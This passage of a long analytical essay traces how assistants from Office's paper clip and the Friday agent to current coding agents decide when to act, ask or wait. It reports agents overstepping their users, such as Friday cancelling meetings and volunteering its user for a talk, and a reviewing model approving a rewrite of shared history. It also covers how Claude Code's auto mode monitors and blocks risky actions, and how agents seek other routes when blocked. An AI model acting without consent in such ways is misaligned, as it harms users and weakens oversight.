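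The product team's recollections agree on what the research contributed when users asked for help. In the Microsoft blog post *More about learning from the past*, Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office, describes a user who clicks Print, cancels and clicks Print again. If the user then clicked on the character, it would suggest help with printing. It could also find the mail merge feature for a user who asked about sending Christmas cards to all their contacts, at a time when most search needed the exact word.

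Sinofsky is less willing to accept the researchers' explanation of the failure. In "042. Clippy, The F*cking Clown", part of his later memoir *Hardcore Software*, he writes that deciding when to appear was the hardest part of the feature, and that the artificial intelligence of the time was not capable of it because Office had too many commands and possible next steps. A Microsoft researcher later told *The Economist* that the product had used too little of the Bayesian technology. Sinofsky found this hurtful because the researchers had worked on the product too.

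Neither explanation fully accounts for the best-known mistake. When somebody typed "Dear" and a name and pressed return, the character said that the user seemed to be writing a letter. It was nearly always right, but people writing a letter don't necessarily want help, and Lumiere had estimated the two separately. Accepting the offer also brought little benefit. According to Hardcore Software, it opened a very complicated series of forms whose options mostly went unused. With a low probability that the user wanted help and a small benefit if they did, an expected-utility rule would probably have kept the character quiet.

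That supports Horvitz's criticism of the rules, but it doesn't show that Lumiere's method would have worked in a product with thousands of commands, because Microsoft never shipped that part. Microsoft did test the product. Horvitz mentions more than 25,000 hours of usability studies for Office 97, and Sinofsky recalls frequent praise for the character in early sessions. But a test session mostly covers a person's first few encounters with a tip, and people probably react differently to the hundredth.

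### Approval prompts

Language-model agents have brought back the question box, now for more consequential actions. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for the user's approval before running each command or changing each file. Unlike LookOut, it asked regardless of how likely the user was to want the action or how much harm a mistake could do.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used these controls. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that newcomers check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

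That is plausible, but the figures compare people at different stages, and those who reach 750 sessions are presumably the ones the product suits. Some may have changed a default they disliked. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. So a good part of the extra interrupting looks like supervision. Whether it is good supervision depends on how trust develops, which is a separate question from how often an agent should ask.

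Later figures make the approval prompts look much worse. Users approved 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate is expected because most commands are harmless. To test whether people read the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and replace one prompt in each session with one for an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

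The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so owners of real code might do better. Anthropic was also comparing them with its own product, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But the decline during the session is what one would expect if each question makes people read the next less carefully.

LookOut's formula assumes that users answer correctly when asked. In the earlier example of sending an appointment to a client, asking had a utility of 0.8 if the user did not want the appointment sent. If users catch only 13.6% of unwanted actions and approve the rest, that utility falls to about 0.11. Asking is then never the best option, because a question that people approve without reading gives them almost no protection and still takes up their time. The program should act if the probability that the user wants the appointment sent is above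 67%, and do nothing if it is below. The utilities are invented, but many other choices of numbers would give a similar result.

People can still answer an agent's questions well. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, since a job can be done in many ways, while whether a command will delete the database is a question of fact. A plan is also easier to judge than a line of code, and users are asked about it once instead of dozens of times. The difference suggests that an assistant should reserve its user's attention for a few questions about what to do, and find another way to check the individual steps.

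Anthropic has moved in that direction. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans started by default in "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions and blocks the risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for another route. The user hears about the block only if the agent asks for the go-ahead or reaches three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Reaching either limit brings back the old prompts. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. In Auto-review, a comparable feature of OpenAI's Codex, a separate reviewing agent gives the final approval (Osmani, *Agentic Autonomy Levels*).

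Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The experiment with paid testers is stronger evidence, because users in the real sessions chose their own mode and flagged sessions are not typical. Together, the two results are evidence against treating constant approval prompts as the safe choice.

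### Help that nobody asked for

A coding agent starts from a request, but an assistant that offers help unprompted has to decide whether to interrupt, as the Office Assistant did. Today's assistants can guess much better what the user is doing.

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a proactive assistant into Fleet, a JetBrains code editor, and observed 15 professional programmers for five days of their ordinary work. The assistant offered to improve their code when an instruction to the editor's AI was ambiguous, when they had just rejected an edit the AI proposed, and after a commit, which records a finished piece of work in the project's history. The idea of making the offer after a commit came from a pilot study, in which one programmer explained that writing code and improving it were separate activities and that the review should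 come later.

The assistant made 229 offers. Programmers took up 52% of those that followed a commit and dismissed 62% of those that followed a declined edit. They took an average of 45 seconds to make sense of a well-timed offer, compared with 101 seconds for a suggestion they had requested.

Kuo and colleagues attribute the difference in acceptance to timing, as Horvitz would have. But a programmer who has just turned down an edit also has fresh evidence that the AI misunderstood the job, which may explain part of the difference. The shorter reading times are also hard to interpret, because people may ask for help with harder things than an assistant volunteers. However, the study tested the assistant in real work, which LookOut's published evidence does not include, and the practical advice is still to wait for a natural break. The assistant was cruder than LookOut in that fixed events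 triggered its offers, as they had triggered the paper clip's tips, though its designers had picked at least one of those events well.

A more ambitious assistant called Gumbo takes its decision rule directly from Horvitz. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes how it watches the user's screen and writes down statements about the user, each with a level of confidence. From a friend's wedding invitation and some recent browsing, for example, it might conclude that the user needs a suit, and propose a search for cheap rentals. It estimates the probability P that the user would value the suggestion, the benefit B, the cost C₁ of an unwanted interruption and the cost C₂ of withholding something useful. Gumbo shows the suggestion if

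P × B − (1 − P) × C₁ > −P × C₂

which rearranges to P > C₁ ÷ (B + C₁ + C₂). An expensive interruption raises the threshold, and a large benefit lowers it.

Horvitz's method was always difficult to apply because someone had to provide all these numbers for each kind of help. Gumbo gets them from a language model that is given the statements about the user, so the old rule can now be used for suggestions that no designer foresaw.

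On its own, the rule let through too many suggestions because it judges each one in isolation, whereas the tenth interruption in an hour is worse than the first. The developers added a limit of one suggestion per minute. That would still permit 480 in an eight-hour day, so the rest of the filtering has to be good. The MIT agent and LookOut seldom had this problem, since invitations and email messages gave them a limited number of occasions to make suggestions. An assistant that can respond to anything on the screen has no such limit.

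Gumbo avoids some of the risk by doing preliminary work before making an offer, provided the work has no irreversible effects. For example, it may look up suit rentals but should not order a suit. Five people used it for four days after a day of silent observation. They gave 25% of its suggestions one of the top two marks on a seven-point scale, and two of them wanted to keep the program. One was delighted by a plan for moving house that accounted for a roommate, a budget and the moving date. All five were acquaintances of the developers, or acquaintances of acquaintances, which may have raised their ratings.

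### Costs and confidence in current agents

Gumbo explicitly weighs how much harm an error would do, but it relies on a language model's guesses, which may be unreliable. The model in the MemPABench tests could hardly predict from a profile when a user would want an assistant to ask first, and how much an interruption would bother the user depends on much the same preference. Lumiere's slider would be a more reliable source, because it records what the user thinks of the last interruption.

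Claude Code's auto mode instead sorts actions by the damage they could do, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. Reading files needs no check, and neither do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewing model, which compares the action with a list of dangerous kinds of action and with what the user has asked for, then allows or blocks it without calculating an expected loss. This is close to what Horvitz described as setting a threshold directly, and here too the threshold implies a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake would be.

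Anthropic's test results give a rough measure of how many more dangerous actions get through when its review blocks fewer harmless ones. The review's first stage, a quick filter, blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first has flagged, which cuts needless blocks to 0.4% of harmless actions but raises misses to 17% of dangerous ones. If one action in a thousand were dangerous (an invented figure), then in 100,000 actions the second stage would prevent about 8,100 needless blocks and let through about 10 more dangerous actions, or about one for every 780 blocks avoided.

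Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious the prevented harm is. After a needless block, the agent usually just has to make one more attempt. 780 such blocks might be acceptable to prevent the loss of a production database, but far too many to prevent the deletion of a branch that somebody can restore. But users might switch off a filter that stopped one harmless action in twelve. The miss rates come from only 52 real incidents, so the estimate is rough. Anthropic reports both kinds of error without weighing them against each other, and advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

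In most of the misses that its engineers examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For instance, when a user said to clean up a proposed change, the model took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In Horvitz's terms, the model estimated the harm reasonably well but set p, the probability that the user wanted the action, too high.

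The early formulas are only as reliable as that estimate. Current models show some awareness of their uncertainty. In the study of agent autonomy, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Anthropic cautions that it may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and a tendency to ask more often on hard tasks does not provide a probability that the formulas could use.

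Gumbo's trials measured confidence more directly. Participants marked the program's statements about them as true or false, and the developers calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the program's stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Of the statements drawn from 18 people's email, 76% were correct, and the score was 0.17. In the five-person trial with screen recordings, 79% were correct, but the score was 0.28.

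*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* calls both results well calibrated and notes that most of the error came from too little confidence. The scores don't justify that description. Assigning 76% confidence to every statement in the email test would have scored 0.18, almost the same as the program did. In the screen trial, assigning 50% every time would have done at least as well as the program. One participant also found that a phishing message had led the program to make a fairly confident and quite wrong statement about their interests. These were all statements about the user's life, which are easier to check than whether the user would like help with it.

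Too little confidence is at least a safer error than too much. In the first worked example, a program that reports 60% confidence when the true figure is 80% asks before filling in a draft and loses only 0.02 in expected utility. If acting means writing to a client, a program that reports 90% when the true figure is 70% sends an appointment when it should have asked, and loses 0.17. A consistent bias is also fairly easy to correct once someone has measured it.

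LookOut had the advantage of a narrow task. After each message, the user either opened the calendar or didn't, so the program could keep learning by comparing its predictions with what the user did. A language-model assistant could keep a similar record for common actions, such as how often its user accepts replies it rated 80% likely to be accepted. Such a record would help less with estimating how much harm a mistake would do. Only 0.8% of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample appeared to be irreversible, and most of those presumably went well. One user's assistant would therefore hardly ever have a serious mistake to learn from, so someone has to tell it beforehand which mistakes would be serious.

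## What the assistant does when the user does not answer

LookOut asked its questions while the user was reading email at a computer, so Horvitz could assume the user would answer. Electric Elves could not rely on this, because its Friday agents often needed a decision from a user who was in a car or another meeting. Meanwhile, the user's colleagues sat in a conference room wondering whether to start, so they lost time if the agent did nothing.

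In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe how their agents at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute handled users who did not answer. Their first design failed, and they list its mistakes and name the people affected.

### The first version of Friday

The team started with CAP's decision trees. CAP had only filled in defaults, but Friday used its trees to act. Whenever it faced a decision, Friday recorded about a dozen features of the situation and asked the user what to do. It also asked whether the user wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. Friday learned one tree from each set of answers, the first to choose the action and the second to choose whether Friday or the user should decide.

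Early tests were promising, but the team noticed that when the tree gave a decision to the user, Friday waited for a reply no matter how long it took. Other people arrived at the meeting, heard nothing from the missing person's agent and wasted their time. The team then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday would take the action its other tree recommended.

The limit helped, but once the agents were running day and night they made four serious mistakes:

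- Milind Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director, having generalised too far from its training examples.
- David Pynadath's agent cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out and it had to choose.
- One agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. It had generalised from a few examples, and again the time limit had forced a decision.

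The cancelled meeting with the director and the unwanted presentation were partly failures of learning, which better technology should help prevent. A language model can recognize without examples that cancelling on a director is risky. The learning method is harder to blame for the cancelled group meeting. Friday was uncertain whether to cancel and Pynadath had not answered, but the time limit forced it to choose. A more intelligent agent would still have lacked the information it needed, although it might have chosen something less drastic.

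The 50 delays add up to about four hours. Each one followed correctly from a rule Friday had learned, but Friday never considered them as a series or accounted for the nuisance to everyone who kept receiving a new start time. Scerri and colleagues thought decision trees might eventually have learned to avoid all these mistakes, but only from a very large amount of data, some of which would presumably have come from more cancelled meetings.

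### Ask, delay, ask again, decide

Under the five-minute limit, Friday followed the same plan for every decision. The team replaced it with a choice among many plans, which they called transfer-of-control strategies. Each is a sequence of steps fixed in advance. A step either passes control of the decision to a person or program, or changes the arrangements with other people to gain time. For example, the agent might ask the user, delay the meeting, ask again, and then decide. It works through the steps until whoever has control makes the decision.

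Comparing strategies requires estimates of how good each party's decision would be, how soon the user is likely to reply, how much the waiting costs everyone else, and what a delay would cost and gain. For the strategy "ask until time T, then decide", the expected utility is:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [U(t) − W(t)] dt + R(T) × [A(T) − W(T)]

U(t) and A(t) are the expected values of a decision made at time t by the user and by the agent, taking into account the harm a wrong decision would do. W(t) is the total value lost by keeping people waiting until time t. P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, and R(T) is the probability that no reply has come by the time limit, T. The integral covers every time before T at which the user might reply. The last term covers the case in which the user doesn't reply by T, so the agent decides after everyone has waited the full time.

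Here is an example with invented numbers. The user's decision is worth 50 and Friday's is worth 15. To avoid calculus, count time in steps of five minutes, and suppose that a user at a desk has a 60% chance of replying in each step if no reply has come before. Waiting five minutes costs 2, and the total triples with each further step as people in the room lose patience. If Friday allows ten minutes, the expected utility is

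0.6 × (50 − 2) + 0.24 × (50 − 6) + 0.16 × (15 − 6) = 40.8

because there is a 60% chance of a reply in the first step, a 24% chance of one in the second, and a 16% chance of none. The table gives the results for other limits. It also covers a user who has only a handheld computer and an 8% chance of replying in each step, and a user at a desk whose agent might do something as harmful as cancelling on the director, so that its decision is worth −100.

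| Friday decides after | Cost of waiting | User at desk | User with handheld | User at desk, risky decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | −100.0 |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 34.0 | 15.8 | −12.0 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 40.8 | 14.7 | 22.4 |
| 15 minutes | 18 | 42.2 | 6.9 | 34.9 |
| 20 minutes | 54 | 41.3 | −18.9 | 38.3 |
| 25 minutes | 162 | 39.1 | −94.3 | 37.9 |

The best limit is 15 minutes for the ordinary decision at the desk, 5 for the user with the handheld and 20 for the risky decision. A fixed limit of five minutes is therefore right for the handheld user, rather short for the ordinary decision and very bad for the risky one. Scerri and colleagues similarly concluded that their own five-minute rule worked when Friday's decisions were about as good as the user's and failed when they were much worse.

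The reply rates in the example are close to the real ones. Users took five minutes on average to answer a dialog box on their workstation and an hour to answer a message on a Palm handheld. They took about two days to decide whether to give a presentation, so five minutes is far too little time to allow for that decision.

A delay can improve the expected result of the risky decision. Suppose that Friday postpones the meeting after ten minutes of silence. This carries a penalty of 8, but people return to their offices and the penalty for further waiting starts again from zero. Friday then allows up to 20 more minutes for an answer. The replies that come in the first ten minutes contribute 39.4. The remaining 16% of cases contribute 0.16 × (38.3 − 6 − 8), or 3.9, so the total rises from 38.3 to 43.3. The delay is worthwhile because Friday would otherwise have to make a decision that it is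 likely to get badly wrong. Scerri and colleagues found that a delay helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high, since extra time makes little difference if the user is about to answer or is out of reach.

The formula also shows when an agent should stop waiting. Waiting another minute is worthwhile as long as the chance of a reply in that minute, multiplied by how much better the user's decision would be than the agent's, exceeds the harm from the delay. If every minute of delay does the same harm and the user is equally likely to answer in any of them, this comparison never changes, so an agent that was right to wait for the first minute should wait indefinitely. A time limit makes sense only if further delay does more harm or a reply becomes less likely as the silence continues.

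### Planning for a user who moves around

A fixed sequence of actions didn't suit Friday's users because their circumstances kept changing. Someone at a desk ten minutes before a meeting might soon be walking towards the right room or driving away from the building. Each move changed the chances that the user would reply and would arrive on time, so Friday needed to reconsider its plan as the sensors reported new locations.

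The team therefore used a Markov decision process, which describes a problem by its possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards or penalties. The probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached its present state. A standard algorithm can then work out the best action for every state, considering both its immediate result and what is likely to follow. Friday could look up that action whenever something changed.

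Each meeting had about 2,800 possible states, which recorded details including where the user was, how long remained before the meeting, and whether the user had replied. Friday could ask the user, wait, postpone or cancel the meeting, or announce that the user would or would not attend. In one published example, it asks the user, gets no answer, waits, and later postpones the meeting by 15 minutes without the user's approval.

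The team's reward formula assigned a value to the meeting and added more if the user was present. It subtracted penalties for keeping colleagues waiting and for contacting the user, with a larger penalty for a phone message than for a dialog box. It also subtracted a penalty for moving a meeting, which depended on the number of people attending, the length of the delay and how soon the meeting would start. An infinite penalty effectively ruled out moving a meeting a fourth time.

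These changes addressed the earlier mistakes. One long delay now carried a smaller penalty than many short ones. The penalty for a wrong cancellation was so large that Friday would ask before cancelling a meeting, and if the user was slow to answer, it could often delay the meeting instead of guessing. Users could also write rules that forbade particular actions.

To see which strategies suited which circumstances, Scerri and colleagues put estimates from the project into their utility formula. These are their results, with the policy that the planning program chose in each case:

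| Meeting and user's location | Decide at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | Delay twice, ask, delay, decide |
| Small, away from department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | Delay twice, ask, decide |
| Small, at meeting room | 14.8 | −200,000 | 39.2 | Ask, decide |
| Large, in office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.7 | Delay twice, ask, decide |
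| Large, away from department | 14.6 | −200,000 trillion | 14.6 | Delay twice, ask, decide |
| Large, at meeting room | 14.5 | −700 trillion | 25.1 | Ask, decide |

The user was an active participant in the small meetings and a passive one in the large meetings. For a small meeting with the user in the office, asking first had nearly three times the value of deciding at once. Adding a delay between asking and deciding raised the value only from 41.9 to 42.05. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first added no value.

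These values come from the builders' own estimates, not from observing how meetings turned out. Some are enormous and negative because the builders assumed that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, so a small chance of a very long silence outweighs everything else. No meeting could be that bad, so the exact numbers mean little. The column does support the conclusion that Friday should not wait forever, but the team already knew that from the first version.

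The last column shows that in four of the six cases, the policy was to postpone the meeting twice before asking the user anything. Scerri and colleagues explain that the early delays gave Friday time to become more certain. But other people had to accept the new times, and whether the policy served them well depends entirely on how heavily the builders penalized a delay.

The builders varied the penalties for moving a meeting and for taking up colleagues' time. Friday asked its user most often when the penalty for moving a meeting was moderate. When it was very low, a mistake did little harm, and when it was high, Friday could confidently leave the meeting where it was. The penalty for colleagues' time had a similar effect, but for a more worrying reason. When it was very high, Friday stopped asking and decided for itself, even though its decisions were poor, because waiting for a user who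 might not answer was penalized too heavily. Friday therefore acted alone most readily under time pressure, when its user would probably have most wanted a say.

Small changes to the settings in daily use made little difference to the policies, which is reassuring because the annoyance of a postponed meeting is hard to measure precisely. The policies were more sensitive to changes around other settings. The team also generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers and found that the best strategy passed control more than once in 70% of cases. But they again assumed that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, which favours taking control back.

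Some decisions did not need the full planner. When Friday's colleagues were choosing a speaker for the weekly meeting, the circumstances varied so little that three lines of code did about as well. The code waited for the group's leader and then decided.

### Seven months of use

Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, with five to ten personal agents running at a time. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, with fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. Most users had about half of their meetings rescheduled, a count that includes regular meetings cancelled because of travel. Friday usually made at least half of the changes without a decision from the user.

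Chalupsky and colleagues' figures give a much lower share, about a quarter. The two counts cover different numbers of meetings and may handle group meetings differently, since one postponed seminar can appear in several users' figures. By either count, the agents acted alone often enough to seriously test their judgment.

Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated any of the four mistakes. Its remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Group members also sent very few emails to announce delays, because the agents announced them instead.

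This is good evidence that the repair worked in that office, but weaker evidence that the agents made the right decisions. The project had no control group that kept arranging its meetings by hand. All three authors were among the users, and they judged for themselves whether the agents' behaviour was reasonable. A count of postponed meetings doesn't separate useful delays from annoying ones. Some users adjusted to a weakness of the program by turning up a minute or two early, in case Friday treated them as late and moved the meeting.

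Friday also had to infer from its sensors who was present. If a user sat reading at a desk without touching the computer, Friday could wrongly record the user as out. Better planning does not correct this error, because the planner starts from the wrong location for the user. The planner also treated any answer as correct. If a user asked for 15 more minutes, Friday planned for the user to arrive 15 minutes later.

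### Time limits in coding agents

In 2026, Claude Code repeated much of the history of the first Friday agent. It has a tool for asking multiple-choice questions during a job, and an unanswered question used to stop the work. Anthropic then added a 60-second limit on waiting for an answer. *make claude code wait for your answer again*, a developer's account, describes looking away for a few seconds to consider which approach to take, then finding that the agent had picked one and started work. This happened three times before the developer realised that it was a feature.

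Thariq, the member of the Claude Code team who made the change, explained in an online discussion that users had complained about questions unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and that Anthropic's own staff had liked the new behaviour. One participant confirmed the problem, having left a job that should have run for hours and returned to find that Claude had stopped early on to ask something. Thariq apologised and said that the feature should have been optional and announced in the list of changes. He had not meant the questions to be a safety check, but some users had come to rely on them as one.

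Anthropic soon made waiting the default again and left the time limit as an option. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, explains that users can choose a limit such as one, five or ten minutes, after which the agent takes whichever answer is then selected in the dialog. The setting works only in a user's personal configuration, so it cannot be turned on through a shared project for everyone who opens it.

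The old analysis may explain why a 60-second limit caused so much trouble. Delaying a coding job normally does about as much harm in the tenth minute as in the first, whereas keeping a room full of people from their other appointments does more harm as the wait goes on. A time limit for a coding job therefore needs the other justification, that silence suggests the user has left. One minute of silence is weak evidence of that, because a question worth interrupting someone for often needs more than a minute's thought. As an invented example, suppose there is an 80% chance that the user is present when the question appears, and that users who are present take two minutes on average to answer, with the same chance of answering at any moment. After 60 seconds of silence, there is still a 71% chance that the user is there and thinking. After five minutes the chance is 25%, and after ten it is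 below 3%.

OpenAI's Codex also acquired a 60-second limit. Aident's *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* explains how to disable it, and warns that an unattended task may then pause forever. By September 2026, Codex's command-line version had a better way to tell a thinking user from an absent one. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026) describes a countdown on each new question that disappears when the user opens the answer box or begins to type. It still can't detect a user who is thinking but hasn't touched the keyboard, much as Friday's sensors missed someone reading quietly.

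Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a more serious version of the fault. In the June 2026 bug report *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user says the time ran out while they were typing an answer. The answer disappeared, and the agent carried on. Cursor's staff replied that recent versions no longer had a time limit, so the user tested leaving the question untouched, typing part of an answer, and choosing an option without submitting it. The limit still took effect in all three cases, though later when the user had been typing.

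In each case, Cursor also sent the model a false message that the user had skipped the questions. Another user complained of the same message in *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, after putting off some questions that required investigation. A user who skips a question probably doesn't mind how the agent settles it, but one who is still looking up the answer cares a lot. Friday's planner kept "no reply" separate from any decision by the user. A language model could use that distinction, for instance by choosing the option that is easiest to reverse, but only if the harness accurately reports that there was no reply.

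### Refusing, waiting or asking someone else

The limits in Claude Code and Cursor applied to questions about how to do a job. When an agent asks permission to do something dangerous, developers more often treat silence as a refusal. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that can run commands on its user's computer. Its documentation page *exec approvals* describes a setting for what to do when the program cannot get an answer. By default, OpenClaw denies a request if it has no way to show it to anyone.

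Dreadnode's *Prompts & approvals* describes a broader rule, under which the system automatically refuses all questions and requests for approval in autonomous mode so that the agent can keep going. The agent receives the same message as it would if a person had said no, and often tries a different approach. This prevents unauthorised actions by the original route, but it has a fault similar to Cursor's, because the agent may mistake the automatic refusal for an objection from the user and abandon an acceptable plan.

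Refusing to act is a sensible response to silence when doing nothing is harmless. If an agent asks to delete some files and nobody answers, the files stay where they are and the user can delete them tomorrow. Friday rarely had a harmless option like this. If it did nothing, people sat in a room waiting, and if it announced that its user would not come, the meeting might go ahead without someone it needed. Friday could avoid both problems by delaying the meeting, an option that a simple refusal does not provide. An assistant that handles invitations, bookings or bills will face the same difficulty, because an offer can expire while the assistant waits for permission to accept. It could similarly tell the other party that an answer will come by Thursday, if the user has allowed it to send such messages.

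Other systems wait for an answer. Anthropic explains that when an application uses the developer version of Claude's agent software, a request for permission or an answer pauses the work until the application responds. The first version of Friday also waited, although here the pause usually affects the person who failed to answer. Cloudflare's *human in the loop* describes how a system can store the state of a task and wait months or even years for approval without keeping the agent running.

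*Research-Native by Construction* (September 2026) describes a scientific agent that users can authorise to settle some kinds of question alone. Even at the most independent setting, it never approves its own permission requests or high-risk steps. The system also records whether a person is attending to each question. If nobody is, the agent stops and no longer spends money on computing. This record is more dependable than guessing from a minute's silence whether the user is there, at least if people remember to disconnect when they leave.

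An agent can also work on something else while it waits. Preloop's *Async Approvals* explains that the programs through which agents call tools often time out after 30 to 60 seconds, but people may take minutes to approve a request. Preloop therefore immediately returns a reference number and a message that approval is pending. The agent continues with other work and checks back until somebody decides. Friday had less use for this because it had usually finished everything else it could do for a meeting before asking whether its user was coming.

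In a system with several agents, another agent may be able to answer. When a question times out, *AutoSwarm* (2026) sends it to the supervisor of the agent that asked, along with the original goal and the evidence so far. The supervisor can ask for clarification, give the work to another agent or remove the need for the answer. If the work continues without an answer, the system tells later steps that the answer is missing and doesn't mark the missing result as accepted. Before an agent starts waiting, AutoSwarm also checks that the recipient isn't waiting for that agent's work, since neither could then proceed. Friday's strategies allowed for a chain of decision-makers too. But a supervising agent can only help if it has access to the missing information, which it won't if the question is whether a user wants to give a talk next month.

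Many developers still have to design for themselves how an agent handles a user who does not answer. In September 2026, someone watching a live session on Microsoft's Agent Framework asked what happens if an agent requests approval and the user never responds. The presenter later wrote an example with retries and time limits, and remarked in *what happens when nobody approves the agent* (2026) that demonstrations usually show the user clicking Approve or Deny. Lecture slides from UT Austin point out that scheduled jobs run with no user to ask, and that a program has an approval step only if its developer builds one.

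### Several agents waiting for one person

Friday planned each decision as though it were the only one. Scerri and colleagues recognised that this was a simplification, because a user who receives many questions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly. The problem has grown now that one person may run several agents at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies it with a mathematical model in which the person is only sometimes available and can answer one question at a time.

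Each agent in the model lacks one piece of information. It can search existing records, ask the person, or work on the parts of its task that don't need the information. For example, an agent buying equipment may not know the longest acceptable delivery time. Suppose there is a 60% chance that an earlier order contains this information, and that each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. Each failed search makes it less likely that the information is there, so the chance of success falls to 21% for the second search and 14% for the third. At some point, asking the person becomes a better use of time than searching again.

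A question stays open until the person answers it. The agent can keep searching in the meantime, and if it finds the information first, it withdraws the question. This removes much of the need for a time limit. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because the person can reply while the work continues. Claude Code used to do nearly the opposite, in that it stopped, waited a minute and then guessed.

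Wang and colleagues also prove that no ranking of questions that scores each task separately is best in every case, because which question the person should answer first depends on what the other agents are waiting for. Calculating the ideal order becomes impractical with many tasks, so their method solves each pair of tasks exactly and estimates how much the two delay each other by sharing one person. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible. It reduced costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for deciding when to ask.

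In a further trial, language-model agents completed every purchasing task correctly under all the methods, and the new method had the lowest average cost in every setting tested. The simulations assume that the agents have good estimates of how likely a search is to succeed and how often the person is available, which a real assistant would have to learn. Electric Elves likewise had to estimate reply times.

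The model also leaves out the hardest part of Friday's job, which was making decisions without all the information it needed. In the model, a task cannot finish until a search or the person supplies the missing information. That is reasonable for a purchase that can wait until the afternoon, but Friday had to act before the meeting was over, whether or not anyone replied.

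## Limits on what an assistant may do

When nobody answers and waiting would do harm, an agent like Friday has to act alone, so its user needs some assurance about what it will never do. Expected utilities don't provide that assurance, because the agent will still take a heavily penalized action if it expects a large enough benefit, and its estimates of the penalty and the benefit may be wrong. From 1994 onwards, several groups tried to rule out some outcomes altogether.

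### Files that a program must not destroy

Weld and Etzioni (1994) argued in *The First Law of Robotics* that an agent should sometimes refuse an order. Their example was a program that is told to bring a computer's disk below 90% full and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents. They took their title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot must put human safety above obedience, and they wanted to state such a rule precisely enough for software to follow it.

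They assumed that the agent used a planner, a program that takes a goal, a description of the current situation and a list of actions with their effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. They added two kinds of constraint to the planner. A "dont-disturb" constraint requires a condition that is true at the start to still be true after every action. In the disk example, the condition is that each file either exists or has a copy on tape. The agent may delete a file that has a copy, but it may not delete a file without one, or erase the tape after deleting the file.

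The agent doesn't have to repair anything that was already wrong. If a constraint protects the privacy of a colleague's files and one of them is already public, the agent may leave it public but must not expose any others. Constraints therefore can never contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

Before adding an action to the plan, the planner compares the action's effects with every constraint. If it finds a conflict, it can respond in four ways. The last column shows how each would apply to a step that would delete a paper with no backup.

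| Response | When it is possible | Deleting the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Not possible, because the paper exists |
| Confront | The effect occurs only in certain circumstances, which the agent can prevent | Not possible, because deletion always removes the file |
| Evade | The agent can keep the protected condition true in another way | Copy the paper to tape |
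| Refuse | Always | Leave out the deletion and look for another way to free space |

If no safe plan exists, the agent refuses the order.

The second kind of constraint, "restore", only requires the agent to clean up by the time it finishes. For example, an agent looking for an old message may have to uncompress some mail files, and should compress them again afterwards. A direct order outranks this constraint, so if the only way to do the job leaves a file uncompressed, the agent does the job anyway. Weld and Etzioni's method finds a safe plan first and then adds the cleanup steps, so it can miss a plan that would have made less mess. They expected this to matter little for files, because most actions on a computer are reversible.

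They also considered giving the agent utilities, as Horvitz later did in LookOut. But a program may have to examine every plan to find the best one, whereas it can stop at the first plan that satisfies a set of constraints.

Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that the method relies on strong assumptions. The agent must know everything relevant about the starting situation, nothing else may change the world while it works, and every action must have exactly the predicted effects. The method also depends on how the constraints are worded. An agent that emptied every document would free disk space without breaking the rule about tape, because the files would still exist at zero length.

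### Telescript's permits

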